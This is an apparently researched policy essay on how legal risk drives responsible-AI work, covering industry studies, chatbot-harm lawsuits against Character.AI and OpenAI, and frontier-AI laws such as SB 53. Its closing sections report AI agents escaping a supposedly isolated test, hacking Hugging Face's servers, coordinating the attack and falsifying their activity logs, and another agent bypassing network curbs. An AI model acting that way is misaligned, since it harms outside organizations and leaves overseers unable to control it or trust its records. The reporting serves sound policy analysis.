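It is also unclear whether investors reward a written policy. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, found that adopting one was not associated with increased funding, but that dropping data, hiring minority programmers and turning down business were. Investors may trust actions that require a sacrifice, or start-ups with more money may find it easier to refuse a customer.

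### Legal risk as an argument for a budget

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 that collected evidence from people working in industry. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI.

More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI staff lacked time, money and colleagues, and leaders resisted their work when it would delay a launch. To win support, staff could offer tools that made the work easier, or appeal to long-term profits, customer demand or the law. The review calls existing and expected regulation "a powerful lever" for obtaining investment, especially in companies that already have strong legal departments. Staff who cited regulation presented their work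 as necessary for selling in regulated markets.

Deng and colleagues cite 11 of the 161 studies for this point. Of the 161, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good evidence of which arguments people use but poor evidence of whether those arguments changed a budget. The review does not estimate how much extra money or staff the legal argument brought in.

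It also describes how staff who have won support may still have too little time to do more than fill in a form. Some companies in finance, human resources and healthcare made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. A manager who saw only the finished report might think the legal requirement had improved the product.

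Larger surveys show that companies can have a policy without using it. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies were still struggling to apply responsible-AI guidelines published by major technology firms. The guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of building a system.

Awareness of responsible AI has grown, but law is only one possible reason. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. European practitioners often attributed their awareness to the GDPR. Australians mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles, which are voluntary, so official guidance may raise awareness even without penalties.

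### Eight employees and the AI Act

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed one attempt to turn legal duties into engineering work at a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was also its AI governance officer. None of its products counted as high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

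The researchers drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025 three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes discussing them. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did and what it could do next. Then they all placed the resulting strategies on a chart according to effort and impact. The paper follows three of these strategies in detail over the next eight weeks:

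| Legal duty | What the company did | Working time | How staff saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of how the system operates | Installed software that traces each step the AI takes | 32 hours | Useful for finding the cause of errors |
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | Checked and documented its existing labels and messages | 2 hours | Already part of the product |
| Prepare technical documentation | Drew diagrams of how the system fits together | 8 hours | "Negligible" value beyond compliance |

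The employees rated duties that helped users or developers as high-impact. Their ratings put technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought mainly served auditors and regulators, in the chart's "Money Pit" area, for work with low impact and high effort. Developers believed they already found risks while debugging and testing. They may have been right about ordinary faults, but formal risk management is also meant to catch rare hazards that debugging can miss, so its low rating could affect accident risk.

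Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that a developer can see the same documentation duty as a way to understand and improve the system or as a way to let outsiders check it. They write that participants engaged genuinely with the first version and performatively with the second. This suggests that a regulator could get better work by explaining how a duty helps the people who carry it out.

But the workshop did not present the same duty in both ways and compare the results. The clearest contrast was between two different duties, logging and documentation. Logging solved a problem the developers already had. Documentation could in theory have helped new employees learn the system, but the developers did not think this justified the effort. The researchers leave testing other framings to future work. A simple test would be to introduce documentation to one group of developers as an aid to fixing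 faults and to another as evidence for an auditor, then compare what they wrote.

The logging project also shows that shared goals can lead a firm to meet only part of a legal duty. After a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay could have meant missing a customer's deadline. The finished tool traced errors well but recorded only which customer organization had used the system. For certain high-risk systems, the Act also requires a record of the individuals who check the results. The developers had built the part they needed, and meeting the remaining requirement would have meant redesigning the software and might have raised privacy problems.

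After the workshop, one participant saw governance as "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources. Participants put their names on the survey and knew that a colleague was running the study, so some may have wanted to please him. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study covered one willing company for eight weeks, which is too little to show whether the change in attitude lasted.

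### How compliance becomes symbolic

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed her theory of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. As Deng and colleagues explain, ambiguous laws encourage companies to set up procedures that courts then accept as evidence of proper care, even if the companies' underlying practices have not changed. The process has several steps:

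1. A law forbids discrimination but leaves unclear what an employer must do to obey it.
2. Employers hire specialists, write policies and create complaint procedures to show that they are trying.
3. Other employers copy these measures, which become the normal signs of a law-abiding company.
4. Courts treat the measures as evidence of compliance without looking closely at hiring and promotion.

By the last step, the companies have helped decide what the law requires of them. Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, in which a law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it regulates. Deng and colleagues note that Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy, and they suspect it may be emerging in responsible AI.

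The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied gained influence from the same legal ambiguity that worries Edelman. Both accounts can be true, because an expert with wide discretion can use it to change products or to produce reassuring documents. To tell which is happening, a researcher would need to know how often the expert's advice delayed, altered or stopped a product.

Symbolic compliance in AI might work through impact assessments, documents in which a company describes whom a system could affect, what could go wrong and what the company will do about it. For example, a law might require an impact assessment for an AI assistant that tells factory workers how to repair machines, without saying how thorough the assessment must be.

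In a hypothetical case, a compliance officer fills in a risk assessment template after the engineers have finished the product. She rates the risk of physical injury as "medium" and lists a message telling workers to check every instruction as a safeguard. A committee signs the form, and the company launches on the original date. If a worker is later injured, the company can produce a complete assessment. If regulators and courts accept it, competitors will copy the template, and a warning message may become the industry's standard precaution.

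She could instead ask the engineers to test the assistant on 500 repairs before the committee meets. Suppose its instructions leave out switching off the power in 10 of them, or 2 percent. At 10,000 repairs a month, that would be about 200 dangerous omissions. The engineers correct the fault and repeat the test, which delays the launch by three weeks.

The two assessments might be equally long and carry the same signatures, but only the second changed the product. A company worried about lawsuits may still prefer the first, for the reasons Ramakrishnan gives.

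Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. A company could evade that requirement too, but test results and a changed launch date would be harder to invent than a risk rating. Better templates may also help. In one of the reviewed studies, Bogucka and colleagues designed an impact assessment with AI developers and compliance specialists. Users praised it for matching the AI Act and fitting into their normal work, but this does not show that it changed any decisions.

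### Safety work with little legal exposure

A team that wins its budget by citing legal risk may have to spend it on legal risk. Suppose the repair assistant's team has 120 hours before launch and three possible tasks. The amounts in the table are invented:

| Task | Hours | Expected legal cost avoided | Expected harm to people avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the privacy notices | 40 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
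| Complete the documentation | 80 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Test for dangerous instructions | 120 | $10,000 | $300,000 |

If the team ranks tasks by legal exposure, it does the first two and saves the company an expected $100,000. Those tasks prevent $17,000 of harm, while the safety test would have prevented $300,000. The test ranks last because injuries from bad instructions may be hard to trace to the company, or because no rule specifically requires it. If courts regularly held companies liable for such injuries, ranking by legal exposure would be closer to ranking by harm prevented.

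Real teams seem to give most attention to the area with the most established law. In all four surveys of practitioners' priorities included in the review by Deng and colleagues, privacy ranked first among responsible-AI concerns. The reviewers link this to existing privacy regulation. The order of the other concerns varied, with reliability and safety ranking above fairness and transparency in two surveys. Privacy may also have come first because it matters in its own right, since members of the public rank it highly too. The surveys measured how important practitioners said each concern was, so they do not show that money moved from safety to privacy.

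Work on newer hazards is probably less likely to get resources. Practitioners told researchers they lacked good tools for assessing emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone in chatbots. Standard fairness software was designed for systems that classify people or things, and a team may find it easier to run that software than to develop a new test for conversations.

Warnings from people outside the team may also get little attention. Many companies hire contractors to label the data their models learn from. These workers may notice unsafe or biased instructions, but they have few ways to report them and often work under tight deadlines. A reporting channel might uncover hazards early, but a lawyer would rarely consider setting one up the most urgent task.

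Some hazards also involve more than one company. A model's developer may not see how customers use it, and a company that builds an application on it may not know how the developer trained it. If each considers a failure mainly the other's legal responsibility, neither has a strong reason to pay for testing the model and application together.

Staff can rely less on the legal argument by making safety checks part of ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, as Deng and colleagues recommend. A manager is then less likely to drop a check when the legal risk seems to fall. But the check still needs a budget and someone with the authority to delay the launch.

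### The EU's postponement of high-risk rules

If staff win resources by pointing to a legal deadline, a later deadline should weaken their argument. Companies now have until at least December 2027 to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Deng and colleagues found that companies had often written policies, created roles and set aside money just because they expected regulation. The postponement could reverse some of this, because a manager can reasonably ask why the work has to be in this year's budget.

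The start-up's experience suggests that a later deadline would make some tasks more likely to be put off than others. Its developers wanted the logging software anyway, so they would probably still have installed it. They saw little use for the technical documentation apart from compliance, so it would be an obvious task to put off. Formal risk management would be about as likely to be delayed, although it has more to do with preventing accidents than the documentation does.

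Delay may sometimes be sensible. The Act provides for a simpler technical documentation form for small companies, but the European Commission had not published it about a year and a half after the Act became law. The start-up could either wait for the form or prepare the full documentation, which it might then have to redo. Official technical standards were also unfinished at the time of the workshop. With more time, a company could avoid wasted paperwork and spend the saved hours on testing, but it could also spend them on new features.

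Firms also have reasons to prepare besides a deadline. The start-up began work even though its products were outside the high-risk category, and it already held two international certifications, one for information security and one for managing AI. Customers who ask for such evidence may keep asking for it regardless of the legal date.

It is not yet clear whether companies have slowed their preparations since the postponement. A general fall in spending would be weak evidence, because budgets also change for other reasons. Because the EU postponed only part of the Act, a better test would compare the hours companies spent on risk management for high-risk systems, which was postponed, with the hours they spent on telling users that they are dealing with AI, which was not. Researchers could ask companies for both figures from before and after lawmakers changed the dates. If the postponement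 caused a slowdown, work on risk management should have fallen relative to work on disclosure within the same companies.

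## Lawsuits over chatbots and young users

Responsible-AI staff once had few laws to cite when they asked for time to test how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. That started to change in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking to the company's character chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April at 16, sued OpenAI in California over ChatGPT. Garcia's case ended in a settlement and the Raines' case seems to have no trial date yet, so no court has found that a chatbot caused either death.

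### The chatbot as a defective product

Garcia alleged that Character.AI designed its app to manipulate users like her son and that the program passed itself off as a real person, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, the Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

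The Raines claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They say the defect lies in features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, that stored personal details in memory, imitated human empathy, flattered users and kept conversations going. The family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

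Plaintiffs have a legal reason to focus on an app's features rather than on what its chatbots say. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's protection of speech covers what chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. Law360 reported that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, a missing age check could be a defect, but a character's gloomy opinion probably could not.

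Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, and she also let claims against Google proceed. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, Futurism reported. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her order is not a finding that the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the order would lead lawyers to bring more cases, whether or not the plaintiffs eventually won.

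### The cases in 2026

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). As a result, no appeals court has reviewed Conway's view that the app is a product, and OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is one.

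In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

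Many of the people in these cases were adults. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), only two of the eight cases in the original request for grouping involved minors.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. Because the claim is about deception, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

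### Legal events and company changes

Regulators and legislators acted while the lawsuits were under way. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency can demand such information without accusing a company of breaking the law.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. Families can therefore help enforce this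 law directly, while California's law on catastrophic risks leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

| Date | Legal or political event | Company change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI limits sensitive content for minors and adds a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
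| 21 May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| 7 August 2025 | | OpenAI publishes safety tests that use longer conversations |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 29 August 2025 | | Meta says its chatbots will stop discussing self-harm with teenagers |
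| 11 September 2025 | The FTC opens its inquiry | |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and other parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and stricter rules for under-18s |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | |
| 14 October 2025 | | OpenAI says it will relax some restrictions, mainly for adults |
| 27 October 2025 | | OpenAI reports better replies to users in distress, adults included |
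| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle | |

Character.AI announced its first limits for minors as Garcia's suit became public. It said it had been hiring safety staff over the previous six months and had recently added a suicide-prevention notice, so some of this work began before the suit but after Setzer's death. It announced its model for teenagers days after the Texas families sued, and said it had been developing the model for about a month.

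The company's largest sacrifice was ending open-ended chat, its main product, for users under 18. It attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced parental controls or age prediction before the Raines sued. In its post of 26 August, the company said recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had prompted it to speak. It justified age prediction by saying that teenagers' safety should come before their privacy and freedom. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, attributes OpenAI's new limits for minors to the lawsuit and adds that the company relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to people without mental health problems, and that the company now had better tools.

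The Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI adopted weaker versions of the first two. It estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and its parental controls require parents to choose to link their account to their child's. The complaint calls the controls cosmetic and alleges that they do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI says it does alert linked parents if its reviewers see signs of acute distress.

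Mathias Habib, aged 15, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched the controls. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI did not notify them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The case may show whether optional controls reach the families who need them, but so far only the parents' account is public in any detail.

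### What the Raine complaint alleges about OpenAI's priorities

The complaint alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

These allegations rely heavily on press reports and statements from former employees, which the family's lawyers selected. Some also concern other hazards. The employees who called the testing "squeezed" worked on catastrophic risks, so they were probably not looking for harm to a teenager in distress.

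OpenAI's test results are stronger evidence because the company published them itself. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges. Such tests usually consist of difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower. But if OpenAI had originally relied on single questions, another month of the same tests might not have revealed the problem.

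OpenAI published the new results on 7 August 2025, 19 days before the Raines sued, so their suit cannot have caused the change in testing. Garcia's suit had been pending for almost ten months when the results were published.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but never stopped a conversation. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text, and copyright holders were already suing OpenAI. This contrast fits the tendency of responsible-AI teams to concentrate on areas with established law. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ending a conversation could leave a person in crisis without help, while refusing to supply a book harms nobody.

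The family's account of ChatGPT's behavior rules is more doubtful. They say that OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, then told it not to "change or quit the conversation" to keep users engaged. But the earlier rule, as quoted in the complaint, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than any discussion of suicide. The later rule also told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. It is unclear from the wording of the rules whether OpenAI wanted longer conversations or thought that a flat refusal would make a distressed user feel rejected.

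OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service. The chat logs it submitted are sealed, so outsiders cannot use them to check either side's account.

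### Lawsuits or publicity

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued, which suggests the suit at least affected the timing. The public also learned much of what it knew from the suits. Adam's parents found his conversations only when they searched his devices after he died, and their complaint put long extracts on the public record. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticized chatbots' memory and other design features, and cited her court filings. The lawsuits therefore produced some of the publicity and political pressure that might otherwise seem like a separate explanation for the firms' changes.

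Companies also changed their chatbots after press reports and proposed legislation. Meta, which was not a defendant in Garcia's case or the Raines', restricted its chatbots two weeks after Reuters reported on its internal rules for conversations with children. A year after Garcia sued, and one day after senators proposed a ban, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

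The dates alone can't separate these causes. The table lists six legal or political events in the 66 days from 25 August to 29 October 2025. Thirty-two of those days fell on the date of an event or within the following week. A company that chose its announcement date at random would therefore have had about an even chance of appearing to respond to one of these events.

Comparing protections for minors and adults might help separate the effect of lawsuits from that of political pressure. Politicians concentrated on children, whereas seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025 mostly concerned adults. If OpenAI then improved protection for adults as much as it had for minors, lawsuits would be the more likely cause. However, its October update for users in distress came before those suits, and the company measured the improvement itself.

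On the available evidence, the lawsuits probably led companies to treat the harm as urgent sooner and gave them specific features to change. Without the lawsuits, publicity about harm to children might still have led to many of the same limits for minors within a year or so. No court had ordered any of the changes in the table or found a company liable, so the firms were responding to what might happen next.

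### Effects on other safety work

People tend to give more help to one identifiable person than to many anonymous ones. A company might similarly move staff to the harm described in a family's lawsuit and away from hazards without known victims, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon. Age prediction and crisis responses need engineers and computing power that other safety teams could use.

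No evidence shows whether the lawsuits have drawn resources away from other safety work. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to publish how many hours its staff spend on each hazard. The Raine complaint quotes Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable future systems, as saying that his team had struggled to get computing power. But he said this when he resigned in May 2024, before the families sued either company, so their lawsuits cannot explain that shortage.

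Lawsuits over harm to identifiable victims can also draw attention to other hazards. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A researcher would need OpenAI's staffing and computing records from before and after August 2025 to tell whether one kind of safety work gained at another's expense. The researcher would have to check both whether total safety resources grew and how the company divided them.

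## Frontier AI developers under the laws of 2025 and 2026

Laws on frontier AI mostly concern disasters that have not yet happened, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, whereas the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI want compensation for past deaths. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such laws. California's and the EU's were in force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. That incident is a chance to examine what difference those laws had made.

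### Thresholds, deadlines and penalties

The three states' laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk, and it imposes its strictest duties on models in that category. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the states' limit, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based.

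| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
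| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent checks | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Annual audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

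California requires larger developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, according to Brookings. They must also assess the risks from using their models internally and share the results with the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets developers submit summaries of these assessments confidentially, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a summary describes careful work.

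New York's law requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules. New York could therefore tighten some details without passing another law.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a compliance check by an independent third party. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, but a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The audits also won't begin soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's disclosure and whistleblower rules take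 effect a year before the framework and audit requirements.

New York's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01 percent of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $300 million. Several violations would raise the total under the state laws, but a large developer that considered only the fines would have little reason to delay a profitable model to comply with them.

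The definition of a reportable incident also limits which incidents developers must report to California. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists cases in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, but the statute covers such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which leaves room for judgment. Under the EU's code, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if it injures nobody.

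### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill included third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). After industry pressure, New York's governor likewise signed a less demanding text than the legislature had passed, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP.

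California's late amendments also reduced the number of employees whom the law protects if they report a danger, and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law mainly protects staff who work on the relevant risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed that managers had cut a test short might be less sure of protection if she reported it.

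Much of what remained was already company policy. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says SB 53 turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties, so that all developers face the same expectations. If so, the law would most affect companies that had made no such commitments. It might only stop the others from dropping their commitments or weakening them, and that effect is hard to observe because nobody knows what they would have done without the law.

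### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

The companies' published frameworks give some evidence of backsliding and of new commitments. The table lists changes at three developers.

| Date | Change | Legal context |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pledges to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities | No law required it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops treating persuasion as one of its main catastrophic risks and allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Before the EU code and SB 53 |
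| September 2025 | Google adds harmful manipulation to its framework | Two months after the EU code named that risk |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 | Days before the law took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | SB 53 in force, but it does not require a pause |

Google's addition of manipulation to its framework is the change most likely to have resulted from the law. The company had signed the EU's code, which lists manipulation as one of four risks. But Google linked the change to its own research on how AI manipulates people, and the addition does not show that the company then tested its models more thoroughly.

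Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and models that sabotage work or escape control. The company said much of it built on what it already did. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause, as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law.

Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the revised policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic may therefore tell the public more about its models than before, while promising to give up less for safety.

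SB 53 might have encouraged this kind of retreat, because it penalizes false statements about risk management. A company that promises to pause and then does not could break the law, so careful lawyers would advise managers to promise only what they are sure to do.

Competition is nevertheless the better explanation for Anthropic's decision. The change refers to rivals, and the pledge was in the voluntary policy rather than the compliance framework. A $1 million penalty would also be small compared with the cost of halting a frontier model. OpenAI had made its own allowance for rivals' behavior in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

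The law did not stop Anthropic from weakening its policy, and it would not stop a company from weakening a compliance framework, because a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the changes within 30 days. Publication makes the weakening easier for outsiders to see, and the prospect of bad publicity may deter some developers. The workplace studies found that publicity worked best where workers had the power to respond. Frontier developers' staff might have some of that power, since their skills are scarce, but no study has tested this.

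By September 2026 OpenAI was committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish these assessments for its latest releases and might have violated SB 53. The allegation is an early example of outsiders using the law to hold a developer to its own written commitments, though it does not show that OpenAI skipped the assessments themselves.

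### The incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave its models a cybersecurity test in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, to look for information that would help them with the test. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 took part in the attack, according to Mission Local's account of a report by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported.

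SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. It had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The office evidently did not think the false log entries were enough to require a report, though they might seem to fit the statute's category for deception.

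The public instead learned of the attack from the companies. Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. California's reporting duty therefore played no visible part in making the incident public. Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 mainly a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of those colleagues, Cuéllar, helped run the 2019 survey of managers and now works at Anthropic.

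Both companies then gave up some development time:

- OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
- Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
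- Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

The transfer of engineers shows a company moving people from one task to another, which is evidence that most of the cases so far lack. It is still an imperfect measure of accident prevention, because reliability work can mean keeping a service online, and privacy work may have little to do with agents that escape a test. The number of engineers also does not show what they did before or how long they will stay in the new work. No comparable transfer seems to have followed after SB 53 took effect in January.

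### Whether legal duties prompted the pauses

The accidents explain the August pauses better than the law does. SB 53 does not require a developer to stop training after an incident. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, six days before the EU sent its first formal requests for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Uber similarly stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, before Arizona's governor suspended them.

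A developer also has a practical reason to stop. Until its engineers know how the agents escaped, they cannot be confident the next test will stay contained, and the agents could damage the company's systems as well as other people's.

Fear of legal consequences may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies described them. OpenAI's lawyers would have expected investigations from the day it disclosed the attack, and the state hearing took place eight days before the company announced its pause. Because the accident caused this legal pressure, the dates cannot fully separate their effects. Minutes of the meetings where managers decided to pause would help, especially if they recorded who raised the law and what the engineers had already recommended.

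The law more plausibly influenced a later pause, because Bonta's investigation had begun by then. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would stop other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). But OpenAI also had a new failure to explain, which might have been enough on its own to prompt the pause.

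The incidents changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August it asked California to extend the law's safeguards to models in training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may now believe stronger rules are necessary. It may also want its competitors to bear the same costs, or expect stricter rules anyway and hope to influence them.

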